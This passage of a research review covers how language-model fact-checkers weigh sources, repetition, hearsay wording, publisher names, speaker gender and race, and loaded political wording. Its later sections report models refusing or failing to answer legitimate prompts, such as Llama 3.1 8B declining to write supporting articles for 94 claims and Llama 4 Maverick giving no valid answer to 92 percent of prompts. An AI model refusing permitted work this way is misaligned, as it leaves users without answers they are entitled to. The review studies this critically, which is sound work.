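*L* = 0.2 × KL(*T* ‖ *S*₁) + 0.8 × KL(*T* ‖ *S*₂)

where *T* is the teacher's answer without repetition, *S*₁ is the student's answer to the same prompt, and *S*₂ is the student's answer when one table appears twice. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the original ones, and the second penalises any change caused by repetition.

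Schuster and colleagues trained the student on newspapers and named people and tested it on government agencies and social media accounts, adding a prompt about credibility. In conflicts between a government table and one without a source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, while the preference for the government table fell from 29.6 to 21.5. In conflicts between government and social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. Because the training data didn't include these kinds of source, the improvement suggests that the student had learned something general about repetition.

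The fine-tuned model differed from the original in its prompt as well as its parameters, so these figures don't show the effect of the training alone. The method also improves only consistency. The student learns the teacher's ranking of sources, and if that ranking is wrong, the student will apply it more reliably.

### How far a reliable source moves an answer

Invented newspapers have no record of being right or wrong, so *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) used 132 real news sites with published reliability scores. It included 22 sites for each combination of reliability (high or low) and popularity (three levels), to measure the effects of reliability and popularity separately.

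They first asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as a country's ratio of teachers to pupils in a given year. The model's answer is its *prior*. Next they gave the model a claim attributed to one of the sites. The claimed number was a third, half, one, two or three times the true value. They then asked, "What do you think now?" The model's second answer is its *posterior*. If the prior is 40, the site claims 60 and the posterior is 55, the model's answer has moved by 15.

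*Source discernment* is the rank correlation between the size of this movement and the reliability of the site. It is 1 if the model's answer always moves further for more reliable sites and 0 if reliability makes no difference. Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.06. Differences in scale between questions could have diluted this correlation, since a population figure can move by far more than a percentage. A second measure avoids this by comparing sites on the same question with the same claimed number. The more reliable site moved the answer further in 51 to 52 percent of these comparisons, where chance would give 50 percent.

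The models' judgments depended little on which site had made the claim. The site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, but both correlations were tiny, at 0.07 and 0.03.

Larger and newer models were better at judging the claims but not at judging the sites. GPT-5 was the best at shifting its answer more for claims that would improve it than for claims that would not, and it kept 92 percent of its correct answers when given a wrong claim. But its source discernment was only 0.03. The result may not hold for the several newer models OpenAI has since released.

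Ashkinaze and colleagues assigned the claims to sites regardless of accuracy, so reliable sites were right no more often than unreliable ones in the experiment. A model could therefore ignore the sites without losing accuracy. Nothing in the models' input indicated this, though, and with real news, ignoring the site would waste useful evidence.

When a prompt asked the models to rate a site's reliability before revising their answer, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, so the models had some information about the sites. If they had shifted their answers strictly according to their own ratings, source discernment would have been near 0.41, but it was 0.09. The shifts had a correlation of 0.46 with the models' own ratings, which means the models used that information only in part.

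Even so, asking for a rating first did improve source discernment, from about 0.03 to 0.09. Three other prompts helped in different ways:

- Asking the model to check its first answer before revising it made it more likely to keep a correct answer.
- Step-by-step reasoning improved two measures of how well the model distinguished helpful claims from harmful ones.
- Telling the model to combine its prior and the new evidence in proportion to the site's reliability improved source discernment, but the model then moved too far in general and gave up more correct answers.

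The last result shows why a single score is not enough to judge a remedy. A detector that gives more weight to sources can become easier to mislead, because it also gives more weight to false claims.

### The effect of hearsay

Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models what a site "said", which might itself have made the models cautious. Jhang (2026) measured the effect of such wording in *Hearsay or Fact?*. Jhang gave models a short description of a scene and asked how likely a further statement about it was. Jhang then added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

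When a sentence began with "Someone said that", the answer moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less in the correct direction in 13 of 15 set-ups. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, the average movement fell from 25.3 to 19.9 points. Giving the sentence somewhat less weight is reasonable, since the speaker is anonymous and could be wrong. But the share of answers that moved in the wrong direction also rose, from 9.2 to 11.7 percent for the same model. Giving sentences less weight would make movements smaller without reversing any, so the wording must also have changed how the models interpreted some of the sentences.

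Detectors made of several agents are vulnerable to this effect, because one agent may summarize "the counters recorded a fall of 16 percent" so poorly that the next agent reads it as hearsay.

But hearsay does not seem to explain the low source discernment. Ashkinaze and colleagues repeated their test on GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini with two other wordings and got similar results. In one, they told the model that a web search had confirmed the site made the claim, and in the other, they presented the claim as a retrieved passage.

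### What models know about publishers

Models can tell publishers apart. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets, asking which had the higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently chose according to the outlet, and larger models usually had stronger preferences. Preferences also varied by subject. When choosing research papers, models selected the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time for medicine and 19 percent for computer vision.

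This knowledge depends on recognising the source's name. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 percent of the time under its full name but only 53 percent of the time under its handle on the social network X. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this by using a name that resembles a trusted one.

Models may have learned more about how prominent a source is than about how accurate it is. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) asked five open models to rank web domains by authority. They measured authority by PageRank, a score that depends on how many important pages link to a site. Given only the domain names, the best model produced a ranking that correlated at 0.75 with PageRank. Ashkinaze and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.41, for reliability, although they used different models and sites. A heavily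 linked site appears often in training text whether or not its articles are accurate, which could explain why popularity influences models more than reliability does.

Adding text from the web page usually made the rankings worse. For Qwen3-8B, one method's correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.29. So a page's content can distract a model from what it knows about the publisher, and the reverse can also happen. As a remedy, Yao and colleagues had the model score pages for authority and keep only the highest-scoring ones before answering. This improved accuracy on 120 yes-or-no questions about subjects such as medicine and current affairs, but it would work less well where the prominent sites are wrong.

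In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) examined how the publisher's name competes with the content inside a model. They showed vision-language models, which read images as well as text, screenshots of news articles in which only the outlet's name or logo changed. They then asked whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the log-odds of "yes" ranged from +6.3 for the *New York Times* to −4.6 for the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. The order of the eight outlets mostly matched professional ratings.

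Each article had a well-sourced version and a version with anonymous sources and sensational language. The log-odds of a "yes" were +1.58 (a probability of about 83 percent) for the poorly sourced version under a respected outlet's name, and −1.00 (about 27 percent) for the well-sourced version under a tabloid's name. Overall, the outlet had 1.8 times as much influence as the quality of the sourcing, and the name of the article's author had almost none.

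Liao and Cao conclude that the model gives more weight to the outlet than to the evidence. But they asked the model about the news *source*, and one badly sourced article is a weak reason to call a good newspaper untrustworthy. Asking whether the article's claims were true might have led the model to give the content more weight. Their results are more informative about how a named source affects the model's judgment than about how often a detector would be wrong.

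One experiment located the effect by copying the model's internal state at one layer from one run into another and measuring how much the answer changed. Copying had little effect in roughly the first 60 percent of the network. The outlet began to affect the answer at layer 19 of 28. Differences in sourcing affected the answer at the same layers and passed through just as efficiently. The outlet and the evidence therefore seem to feed into a single judgment, and the outlet usually has more influence because it produces a larger difference there.

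The model could also assess the sourcing. When Liao and Cao asked whether the article cited specific named sources, the model's answers depended on the content and hardly changed with the outlet. Similarly, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models have relevant knowledge but fail to apply it fully.

Liao and Cao compared two ways of weakening the outlet's influence. Adjusting the model's internal state along a direction linked to credibility reduced that influence by 41 percent, while a one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced it by 89 percent. Khan and colleagues, however, found that instructions to disregard the source were largely ineffective. Liao and Cao's articles had obvious signs of good or bad sourcing, which the model could use instead of the outlet's name. The news stories in Khan and colleagues' study may not have differed so plainly.

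### Too much weight on nationality, too little on reliability

These studies seem to conflict. Stating the source's nationality can reduce a model's agreement with a statement from 85 percent to zero, while naming a reliable news site instead of an unreliable one hardly changes a numerical answer.

Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers report their results. The large nationality effects come from a few political topics, while DeepSeek's average over all topics was 6 points. Ashkinaze and colleagues report averages over every question, most of them about matters on which no site is known for a particular view. The tasks also differed in how much the source could matter. Schuster and colleagues' models could use only the source to choose between two invented dates. In the numerical test, the models had their own answer and could judge whether the claimed number was plausible.

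The cues also differ in how many steps the model needs to use them. The phrase "a person from China" is closely associated with an official position on Taiwan, which the model can compare directly with the statement. To use a site's reliability, the model has to recognise the site, recall its record, and then apply that record to a claim that has no particular connection to the site. The experiment in which models rated sites first suggests that they lose information both in recalling the record and in applying it.

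A general instruction to give the source more or less weight is therefore unlikely to solve both problems. Less weight should reduce the nationality effect, but it would also discard the little use that models make of a publisher's record. More weight might improve the use of that record but also strengthen stereotypes about nationality.

None of these studies varied both nationality and reliability on the same claims, so they can't show whether telling a model to rate a source's reliability first would weaken or strengthen the nationality effect. The models might use nationality to estimate reliability. A direct test would attribute each claim to reliable and unreliable sources from several countries, ask the model whether the claim is true or false, and measure both effects in the same model.

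## When only the speaker's gender or race changes

Personal traits other than nationality could also affect how a detector treats a speaker. Researchers have tested the effect of gender directly, using real political statements. The evidence on race comes from tasks that only partly resemble fact-checking.

### One statement, three job titles

Chalehchaleh and colleagues started with LIAR, a dataset of short statements that PolitiFact checked over about a decade. The dataset includes the speaker's job or affiliation for 9,223 of these statements. A language model generated neutral, male and female versions of each job title, and the researchers checked them all by hand. "Congress Member" became "Congressman" and "Congresswoman", while "Artist" became "Male Artist" and "Female Artist".

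The researchers removed 491 entries whose speaker was a group or not a person, such as a social media post. They removed another 489 because the title or the statement revealed the speaker's gender or identity, or because they could find no neutral wording. That left 8,243 statements, 3,438 false and 4,805 true.

The six models were GPT-4.1 Mini and five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The prompt described each model as a fake news detection expert and gave it only the job title and the statement, with no search tool. Each judged every statement under all three titles in five runs, giving almost 124,000 verdicts per model.

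Llama-3.2 3B, the smallest model, had the highest flip rates, over 23 percent for every pair of titles. The rates were 14.2 to 14.6 percent for Phi-4 14B and 5.8 to 7.1 percent for Qwen-3 14B. GPT-4.1 Mini's verdict differed between the male and female titles for 6.5 percent of statements, and between the neutral title and either of the others for 10 to 11 percent. Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B fell within the range of the other models. The sensitivity index, which counts any difference in verdict across the three titles, ranged from 9.79 percent for Qwen-3 to 35.13 percent for Llama-3.2.

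### How much of the instability is about gender

Chalehchaleh and colleagues conclude that "gender presentation alone drives substantial prediction instability". Their data don't establish this because they include no baseline from rerunning the models on unchanged inputs, and random variation alone could produce even Llama-3.2's flip rates.

Llama-3.2's flips also look more like noise than like a reaction to gender. Its verdict changed on 23.1 percent of statements between neutral and male titles, and on 23.6 percent between female titles and either of the other two. If gender caused most of the flips, changes involving female titles should be clearly more frequent. Most flips between male and female titles also cancel out, since about 12.9 percent of statements were judged false only with the male title and 10.7 percent only with the female title. The share of "false" verdicts was therefore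 2.2 points lower for female titles than for male titles, and it was practically the same for male and neutral titles.

Five of the six models were more sensitive to the speaker's title when the statement was true, by 1.6 to 8.0 points. Chalehchaleh and colleagues suggest that gender has more influence when a claim has no obvious sign of being false. However, a model without evidence may have lower confidence in its verdicts on such claims, which would make its answers vary more whatever the title. This instability could matter in practice even if gender plays no part, because unstable verdicts on true claims produce false positives.

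A different task gives a rough idea of how inconsistent GPT-4.1 Mini can be. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked the model 50 times which of two answers was better, for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.9 percent of its choices differed from its most common choice for that question, so two runs picked at random would disagree at least that often. This rate is higher than any of the model's flip rates in the gender experiment. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and varied their order, so the figure can't serve as a noise floor for fact-checking. But it shows that a model's choices can vary this often with no demographic cue in the prompt.

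None of this proves that the flips are noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues stress that a flip rate within the noise floor is uninformative and shouldn't count as evidence of no effect.

### Small gaps in both directions

The directional results are firmer, because five of the six models had significant gaps after the Holm correction (p < 0.002 for each). The table shows the differences, in percentage points, in the share of statements each model labelled false. The smallest differences between man and neutral can be calculated by subtraction from the other published figures.

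| Model | Man minus neutral | Woman minus man | Cohen's *d*, woman and man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | +3.3 | −2.3 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | +2.6 | −2.3 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | about 0 | −2.2 | 0.10 |
| Phi-4 14B | −1.0 | +0.8 | 0.04 |
| Qwen-3 14B | −1.0 | +0.7 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | not significant | −0.3 (not significant) | none given |

Gemma-3 and Llama-3.1 labeled statements false more often when they were attributed to men than to women. If the same 10,000 statements were attributed first to men and then to women, Gemma-3 would label about 230 more of them false when the speakers were men. The largest effect in the experiment, between neutral and male titles with Gemma-3, had a *d* of 0.17, which is below the usual threshold for a small effect.

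Chalehchaleh and colleagues describe Phi-4 and Qwen-3 as slightly sceptical of women and call the effect negligible. That scepticism appears only in comparison with men. Adding the two columns shows that both models labelled statements false 0.2 to 0.3 points less often under a female title than under a neutral one, so they seem to have given men a small advantage without penalising women. Llama-3.2's verdicts instead favoured women and treated men about the same as speakers of unstated gender.

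These gaps are unlikely to be chance, but the wording of the titles could have caused some of them. Only 562 of the 8,243 original titles had gendered wording, so the researchers had to construct male and female forms for the rest. Journalists rarely write "male judge" unless the judge's sex matters to the story, and the phrase may have associations that "councilman" doesn't. Some of the invented speakers are also implausible. One published example attributes a statement to a "Former Female President", though the United States has never had one. The researchers could use their existing data to check whether the wording contributed to the gaps, by comparing natural pairs such as "councilman" and "councilwoman" with pairs that differ only in an added "male" or "female".

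Other research suggests that the average effect of gender is small. Schuster and colleagues found only a weak preference for women when sources conflicted. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models compared explanations and pieces of creative writing that carried labels describing their authors. Gender labels hardly changed the models' choices, and the small shifts had no consistent direction, while labels for age and education had clear effects. But those models were judging quality, and labels could affect judgments of truth differently.

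### The GPT-4.1 Mini result

GPT-4.1 Mini had no significant gap between male and female speakers, which Chalehchaleh and colleagues take as evidence that fair automated fact-checking is achievable. They also call it their most stable model, although Qwen-3 had a lower sensitivity index, at 9.8 percent compared with 13.9 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini.

This model's disagreements were unusual in that the neutral title most often got a different answer from the other two. This happened for 7.4 percent of statements, compared with 3.0 percent for the male title and 3.5 percent for the female one. The researchers suggest that explicit gender words trigger the model's safety training and make its answers more consistent, while its answers for a neutral title depend more on learned associations. This is a conjecture, because they had no access to the model's training and didn't compare versions of the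 model with and without safety training.

A simpler explanation is that "Male Judge" and "Female Judge" resemble each other more than either resembles "Judge". Adding any irrelevant adjective might have the same effect, and a test with "Left-Handed Judge" would show whether it does.

The five runs could also help test the safety explanation. If neutral titles only made the model less consistent, without changing its average answer to any statement, the flip rates imply that two runs with the same neutral title would disagree on about 15 percent of statements, compared with about 6.5 percent for two runs with the same gendered title. If the actual disagreement rates were similar for all three titles, the wording must have shifted the model's answers to particular statements. Finding the predicted difference would still not show that safety training caused it.

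### A reporter's race

The closest test of how a speaker's race affects credibility used a game of chance. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) told models about two urns with different shares of red and blue chips. The model was shown one chip from one of the urns, but not told which urn it came from. Another participant then reported the colour of a second chip from the same urn, and the model estimated how likely the report was to be true. The reports were true 80 percent of the time, but the model was not told this. Only the description of the participant changed, for example from "a white male professor" to "a Black male professor".

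An estimate of exactly 0.5 makes the report uninformative, because a reporter who is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. Arnold and colleagues treat this answer as a refusal to assess the reporter. They had good reason to separate it from mild distrust, because the models often answered 0.5 but hardly ever gave a figure between 0.5 and 0.6.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, showed the widest gap. At high reasoning effort, it declined to assess 46 percent of Black reporters and 9 percent of white ones. When it did make an assessment, it trusted Black reporters slightly more, at 0.85 on average against 0.81. Counting every refusal as 0.5 gives the overall trust:

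- Black reporters: 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.69
- White reporters: 0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.78

A study that excluded the refusals would therefore report a small bias in favour of Black reporters, even though the model used less of what they said.

Other models behaved differently. GPT-5.6 Terra, a larger model, declined white reporters more often than Black ones. Claude Opus 5 never declined anyone and trusted Black reporters slightly more. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined about three-quarters of each group. With Claude Fable 5.1, a safety filter blocked 66 percent of prompts about Black reporters and 41 percent of those about white reporters before the model could answer. The results show that one model can discount Black speakers while its stated trust suggests the opposite, but not that language models in general discount them.

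Chalehchaleh and colleagues excluded any statement for which a model gave an invalid answer in any run, under any title. That removed 7.2 percent of statements for Phi-4 and almost none for the other models. If Phi-4 refused more often for one gender, the exclusion would have hidden it. The risk of missing such a bias is greater for detectors that can answer "not enough information", because that label looks impartial even if the detector uses it mostly for one group.

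Instructions made the results worse in the urn game. When warned that reports are not always accurate, Luna at low effort declined 72 percent of Black reporters (up from 34) and 37 percent of white ones (up from 13). When told to treat the description as irrelevant, it declined 63 to 93 percent of every group, including reporters with no description. Feedback worked better in a twelve-round version, where Arnold and colleagues scored the model's estimates and revealed after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the racial gap in trust was below 0.02 in four of five configurations. A fact-checking system could learn from feedback only about speakers whose earlier claims someone has checked.

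A claim about a coloured chip from an urn involves no politics and no facts that a model could have learned. A model could compare a real claim with evidence or its own memory, so the speaker's race should have less influence. But a real claim can also evoke stereotypes that a coloured chip doesn't.

### Names and dialect

The phrase "a Black participant" states race outright, which news articles seldom do. A model is more likely to infer race from a name or dialect, and these cues can have very different effects. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested both cues on 19 models, which produced more than four million judgments. One experiment used short biographies that differed only in the person's first name, and the other used the same message written in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English.

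The names had mostly small effects. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with typically Black names as more aggressive, but the difference averaged 1.2 percentage points and was significant for only one model. Dialect had much larger effects. On average, the models called speakers of the African American dialect intelligent 18 points less often and hireable 31 points less often. Names had the opposite effect on hireability, giving people with typically Black names a 3-point advantage. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors most often look for, and may have overcorrected. The dialect experiment used only 35 pairs of texts, and the models did not judge whether a text was true in either experiment.

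*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared cues such as names, dialect and earlier conversation in nine combinations of task and model. In eight of the nine, the direction of the racial difference depended on the cue, and the same was true of gender. A conclusion based on a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues 32 percent of the time for race and 23 percent for gender.

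Chalehchaleh and colleagues used only job titles, so their results may not hold for a detector that sees a speaker's name. When a quotation is in dialect, the cue to the speaker's identity is part of the claim itself, so removing the name won't remove it.

### Racial personas and emotional tone

A persona is an identity that a model is instructed to adopt. AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, used personas to study race and misinformation together. Their models rated how a person of a given race, gender and age would feel about a headline. They did not judge a speaker or decide whether anything was true.

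The study used headlines from PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checking site. The researchers gave four small models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano) each headline without a label and, in a separate prompt, with a statement that fact-checkers had confirmed it as true or false. The models chose one of three words on each of six scales, such as "happy", "neutral" or "unhappy". The researchers ran every prompt six times with the words in different orders and kept a rating only if at least four runs agreed.

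In the first experiment, which used no personas, the models rated 1,000 false and 1,000 true headlines. Labelling the false headlines as false raised the share of positive ratings from 15 to 68 percent, but labelling the true headlines as true raised it only from 27 to 30 percent. This difference is not surprising, since learning that an alarming story is false is good news.

The second experiment used 300 false and 300 true headlines and twelve personas, which combined three races (Black, white and Asian), two genders and two ages. The researchers could reliably compare Black and white personas in 92 combinations of model, scale and condition. The ratings differed significantly in 84 of these, and the Black persona received the more negative ratings in 82 of the 84. For false headlines without a label, the median odds ratio was 0.64, which means that if a white persona had a 50 percent chance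 of a rating above a given point on the scale, a Black persona would have about a 39 percent chance.

AlDahoul and colleagues also considered whether the difference reflected reasonable concern about news on racism or policing. Two of the researchers marked every headline about race, immigration or policing, which came to 42 of the 600. The difference was just as large on the other 558. This supports their view that the models associate Black people with negative emotions in general, though they say the study's design can't prove it.

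Telling the models whether a claim was true did not reliably reduce the gap. When the claim was labeled "false", the gap grew on five of six scales for GPT-5.4 mini and on three for Nemotron. It narrowed or reversed for Claude, and Llama's results were mixed. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4 mini's ratings of confidence were 0.14 lower for Black personas without the label and 0.59 lower with it.

The count of 82 out of 84 overstates the independent evidence, because the six scales overlap and every comparison uses the same headlines. As its authors acknowledge, the study also used one prompt wording and fixed answers, and it didn't examine text that the models wrote freely or its effect on readers. The prompt with the label also told the models to reflect on their response, so the effect of the label can't be separated from that of the instruction. Many ratings had to be dropped because they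 depended on the order of the words. In the worst case, where every missing rating for a Black persona was as positive as possible, 49 of the 82 differences would remain.

Since the prompt supplied the verdict, these results can't show that a detector judges claims false more often when the speaker is Black. They matter for services that explain a fact-check in the voice of a persona, where a correct verdict could come with a different emotional tone for different identities. Personas can also affect verdicts. In *Belief-Sim*, some models changed their judgment of a claim when the persona's demographic traits changed, and justified the new answer with assumptions about people of that gender, age or education. A detector that uses a jury of personas could bring in such assumptions even without being told who the speaker is.

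### What remains untested

None of these experiments changed only the speaker's race while having a model judge whether a real claim was true. Chalehchaleh and colleagues list race and age as subjects for future work. Their design also leaves out non-binary speakers and combinations such as race with gender. A detector might treat Black women in a way that can't be predicted from its average treatment of women and of Black people.

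Their statements were all in English and came from American politics. In French or Spanish, many job titles have no neutral form, and the grammar of a first-person statement can reveal the speaker's gender even without a title. Results for race may not carry over between languages either. Arnold and colleagues found that when GPT-5.6 Luna declined to assess a reporter, its explanation mentioned race in 65 percent of cases for "Black" in English, 70 percent for "afrodescendiente" in Spanish, and none for "negro", the ordinary Spanish word for "Black".

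The gender experiment is also out of date. GPT-4.1 Mini is from April 2025, and the other five models are small. The GPT-5.6 and Claude models differed from one another in the urn game, so there is little reason to assume that newer systems behave alike. All six models in the gender experiment answered without outside evidence. Providing it might reduce the influence of the job title, but no one has repeated the experiment with a search tool.

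## Politics, topic, genre and language

A detector whose verdicts don't depend on who is speaking can still be unfair if it is biased against certain subjects or ways of writing. This kind of bias is harder to test for than gender bias. A researcher can change "councilman" to "councilwoman" without changing the claim, but changing a text's politics, genre or language often changes what it says. Many studies therefore compare different texts, which may also differ in accuracy.

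### Fact-checks on X

Users of the social network X can tag a chatbot under a post to ask whether the post is true. The news site Indicator reports that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok, the chatbot built into X, in its first six months there. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) analysed 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, from February to September 2025. These requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots and were mostly about politics, economics and current events.

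Users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true for Perplexity. Members of both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often.

This gap alone doesn't show that the bots are biased against Republicans, because even a perfect detector will produce a gap if one group makes more false claims. The users also chose which posts to check. If accounts on both sides posted equally many falsehoods, but people questioned Republican posts only when they looked dubious and Democratic posts more or less at random, the Republican posts in the data would contain more falsehoods. If people instead questioned even ordinary Republican posts, the data would understate any real difference in accuracy.

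Earlier studies that used professional fact-checkers or crowds of ordinary people found the same partisan gap, which makes a real difference in accuracy more plausible. The gap is also unlikely to come from bots adjusting their ratings to suit their users' politics, since Grok rated Republican posts lower even though its users leaned Republican. But even if one party's posts are less accurate, a bot could still exaggerate the difference. Researchers could test for this by taking posts that human fact-checkers had found accurate and comparing how often the bots rejected each party's posts.

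Renault and colleagues had human verdicts for a sample of 100 posts, which is too few to test whether a bot agrees with fact-checkers more often on one party's posts than on the other's. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers on 54.5 percent of the sample and Perplexity on 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0 percent of the time. If half of the sample came from each party, the difference between a bot's agreement rates for the two parties would have a margin of error of about 20 points, so only a very large bias would be detectable.

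The two bots gave the same rating to 52.6 percent of the posts they both rated. On 13.6 percent, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false. The remaining third were milder disagreements. So the verdict a user gets depends considerably on which bot they ask. It also depends on how they reach the bot. Versions of Grok that developers can access directly agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

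In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, the bots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. The bots may also be displacing human checkers. Indicator describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou, who estimate that activity in Community Notes, the programme in which X users write and rate corrections, fell in the three months after Grok's launch.

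### Swapping loaded words

In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) avoided the problems of base rates and selection by giving models two versions of the same claim, with one word changed to a euphemism or a *dysphemism*, a harsher term for the same thing. In one German pair, "social contributions" became "mandatory contributions", which moved the claim to the right politically. The second term makes the same payments sound like an imposition.

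They collected 126 such word pairs from published sources and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, generate another 450. They then searched German news articles, tweets and fact-checked claims for sentences containing these words. They kept a pair of sentences only if two annotators agreed that the swap had left the facts unchanged, which left 930 of the 3,677 candidates. Of the original claims, 577 were true and 353 false.

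Five annotators then decided whether each swap moved the claim left, right or in neither direction. They also marked words that expressed an opinion, such as "dirt slingers" for coal power plants, as *judgmental*. Six models judged each version three times, answering only true or false.

Jakob and colleagues used logistic regression to separate the influence of these factors. In simplified form, their model is

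log-odds of "true" = *β* + *α*₁*g* + *α*₂*b* + *α*₃*j*₁ + *α*₄*j*₂ + *α*₅*s*

where *g* is whether the original claim was true, *b* is the model's average verdict on the original claim, and *j*₁ and *j*₂ are whether the original word and its replacement are judgmental. The last variable, *s*, is −1 for a shift to the left, 1 for a shift to the right and 0 for no shift. Including *b* means that the regression measures how the new word changes the verdict, whatever the model thought of the original claim.

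Substituting judgmental wording made every model significantly more likely to answer "false". The wording's political leaning had a significant effect in only six of 33 tests, and the direction of the effect varied. OpenAI's o4-mini favoured left-leaning wording on social topics and right-leaning wording on economic ones. Llama 4 Maverick favoured left-leaning wording, while the direction for the older Llama 3.3 depended on the prompt. GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1 and Mixtral 8x22B showed no significant effect.

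Even the significant results are uncertain. Jakob and colleagues corrected for two comparisons, but a Bonferroni correction for all 33 tests would set the threshold at about 0.0015. Only the result for Llama 4 Maverick on all topics (p = 0.0002) would remain significant.

A political effect could still matter where it exists. For Llama 3.3, *α*₅ was −0.23 across all topics. If the model had a 50 percent chance of accepting a claim with politically neutral wording, it would have about a 56 percent chance with left-leaning wording and 44 percent with right-leaning wording. The effect would be much smaller for claims the model was almost certain to accept or reject.

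The study may also underestimate the effect of political leaning, because the annotators often disagreed about the direction of the shift. Their agreement was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If many labels are wrong, a real effect is harder to detect. All five annotators were libertarian according to a political test, and most were economically left-wing, so their idea of a neutral word may differ from that of other Germans.

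Whether the distrust of judgmental words counts as bias depends on the word. The dataset treats "government" and "puppet government" as factually equivalent, but "puppet government" adds an accusation, and a detector could reasonably reject a claim because of it. "Dirt slingers" adds little except contempt. Jakob and colleagues suggest that the models have learned that emotionally loaded language is less common in reliable texts. Such language is a useful clue when nothing else is known, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular figure is correct.

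This tendency could produce a partisan gap even in a model with no political preferences. If one party's supporters use more loaded language, a detector that is more likely to reject claims worded that way will reject more of their true claims. Swapping words can't show whether this happens on X. It also can't show how a model would treat the same claim from a Republican and a Democrat, because neither study changed the speaker's party.

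To reduce the bias, Jakob and colleagues added the instruction "Evaluate objectively and independently of opinions or political interpretation." The effect of judgmental words remained. Llama 3.3 no longer favoured left-leaning wording overall but began to favour right-leaning wording on economic topics. Llama 4 Maverick failed to give a valid answer to 92 percent of the prompts, up from 15 percent without the instruction. Jakob and colleagues suggest this may be a sign of caution, since the model's output cited a lack of context, but failing to answer most prompts does not make a detector fairer in any useful sense.

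The choice of model made a larger difference than any of these words. About 62 percent of the original claims were true. GPT-4o mini gave the original claims an average score of 0.76, where 1 means that it always answered "true", while o4-mini's average was 0.27. o4-mini was therefore much less likely than GPT-4o mini to label a true claim "true", whatever the claim's politics.

### Looking for evidence on one side

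The models in that study had no evidence to consult. When a system searches for evidence, a political or other slant can enter through the search, before the model judges the claim. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied this in HerO, an open fact-checking system. HerO first has a language model write imaginary fact-checking articles about the claim, then searches for real documents that resemble them. For the tram claim, an imaginary article might mention traffic counters and so lead the search to the city's data. HerO then turns the documents into questions and answers and labels the claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

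Bakke and Heggelund ran the system on 500 claims with Llama 3.1 8B. In separate runs, they told the model to write articles that supported the claim, refuted it or gave a balanced view. They compared these runs with the original system, whose prompt is neutral.

The model refused at least one request to write a supporting article for 94 of the 500 claims, but it refused requests for refuting or balanced articles for only two. One claim it wouldn't support was that 5G causes COVID-19. Refusing to support a dangerous falsehood is understandable, but such refusals make it harder to find evidence for a claim that sounds dangerous and turns out to be true. They could also weaken debate systems in which one team of agents has to defend every claim.

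The instructions changed which documents the search found. Bakke and Heggelund measured the overlap between two searches by dividing the number of documents that both found by the number that at least one found. The overlap was 0.42 between the supporting and refuting searches, and 0.56 between the refuting and balanced ones. They summarise this as about half of the documents being unique to each perspective, which slightly overstates the difference. If two searches return the same number of documents and their overlap is *J*, each shares 2*J* / (1 + *J*) of its results with the other, which is 59 percent for 0.42 and 72 percent for 0.56.

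The final labels changed little. The supporting prompt raised the share of "supported" verdicts by 4 percentage points and lowered the share of "refuted" verdicts by the same amount, a net change of 20 claims. With the other prompts, no label's share changed by more than 0.8 points. Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the model may have relied on a few key documents that every search returned, or that the different documents contained much the same information.

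However, these totals can hide changes that cancel out. Bakke and Heggelund traced one false claim, which accused a politician of links to hospice fraud, through all four versions of the system. The refuting and balanced versions correctly labelled it "refuted", the supporting version labelled it as having conflicting evidence, and the original version labelled it as having too little evidence. A count of how many individual verdicts changed would show whether this claim was typical.

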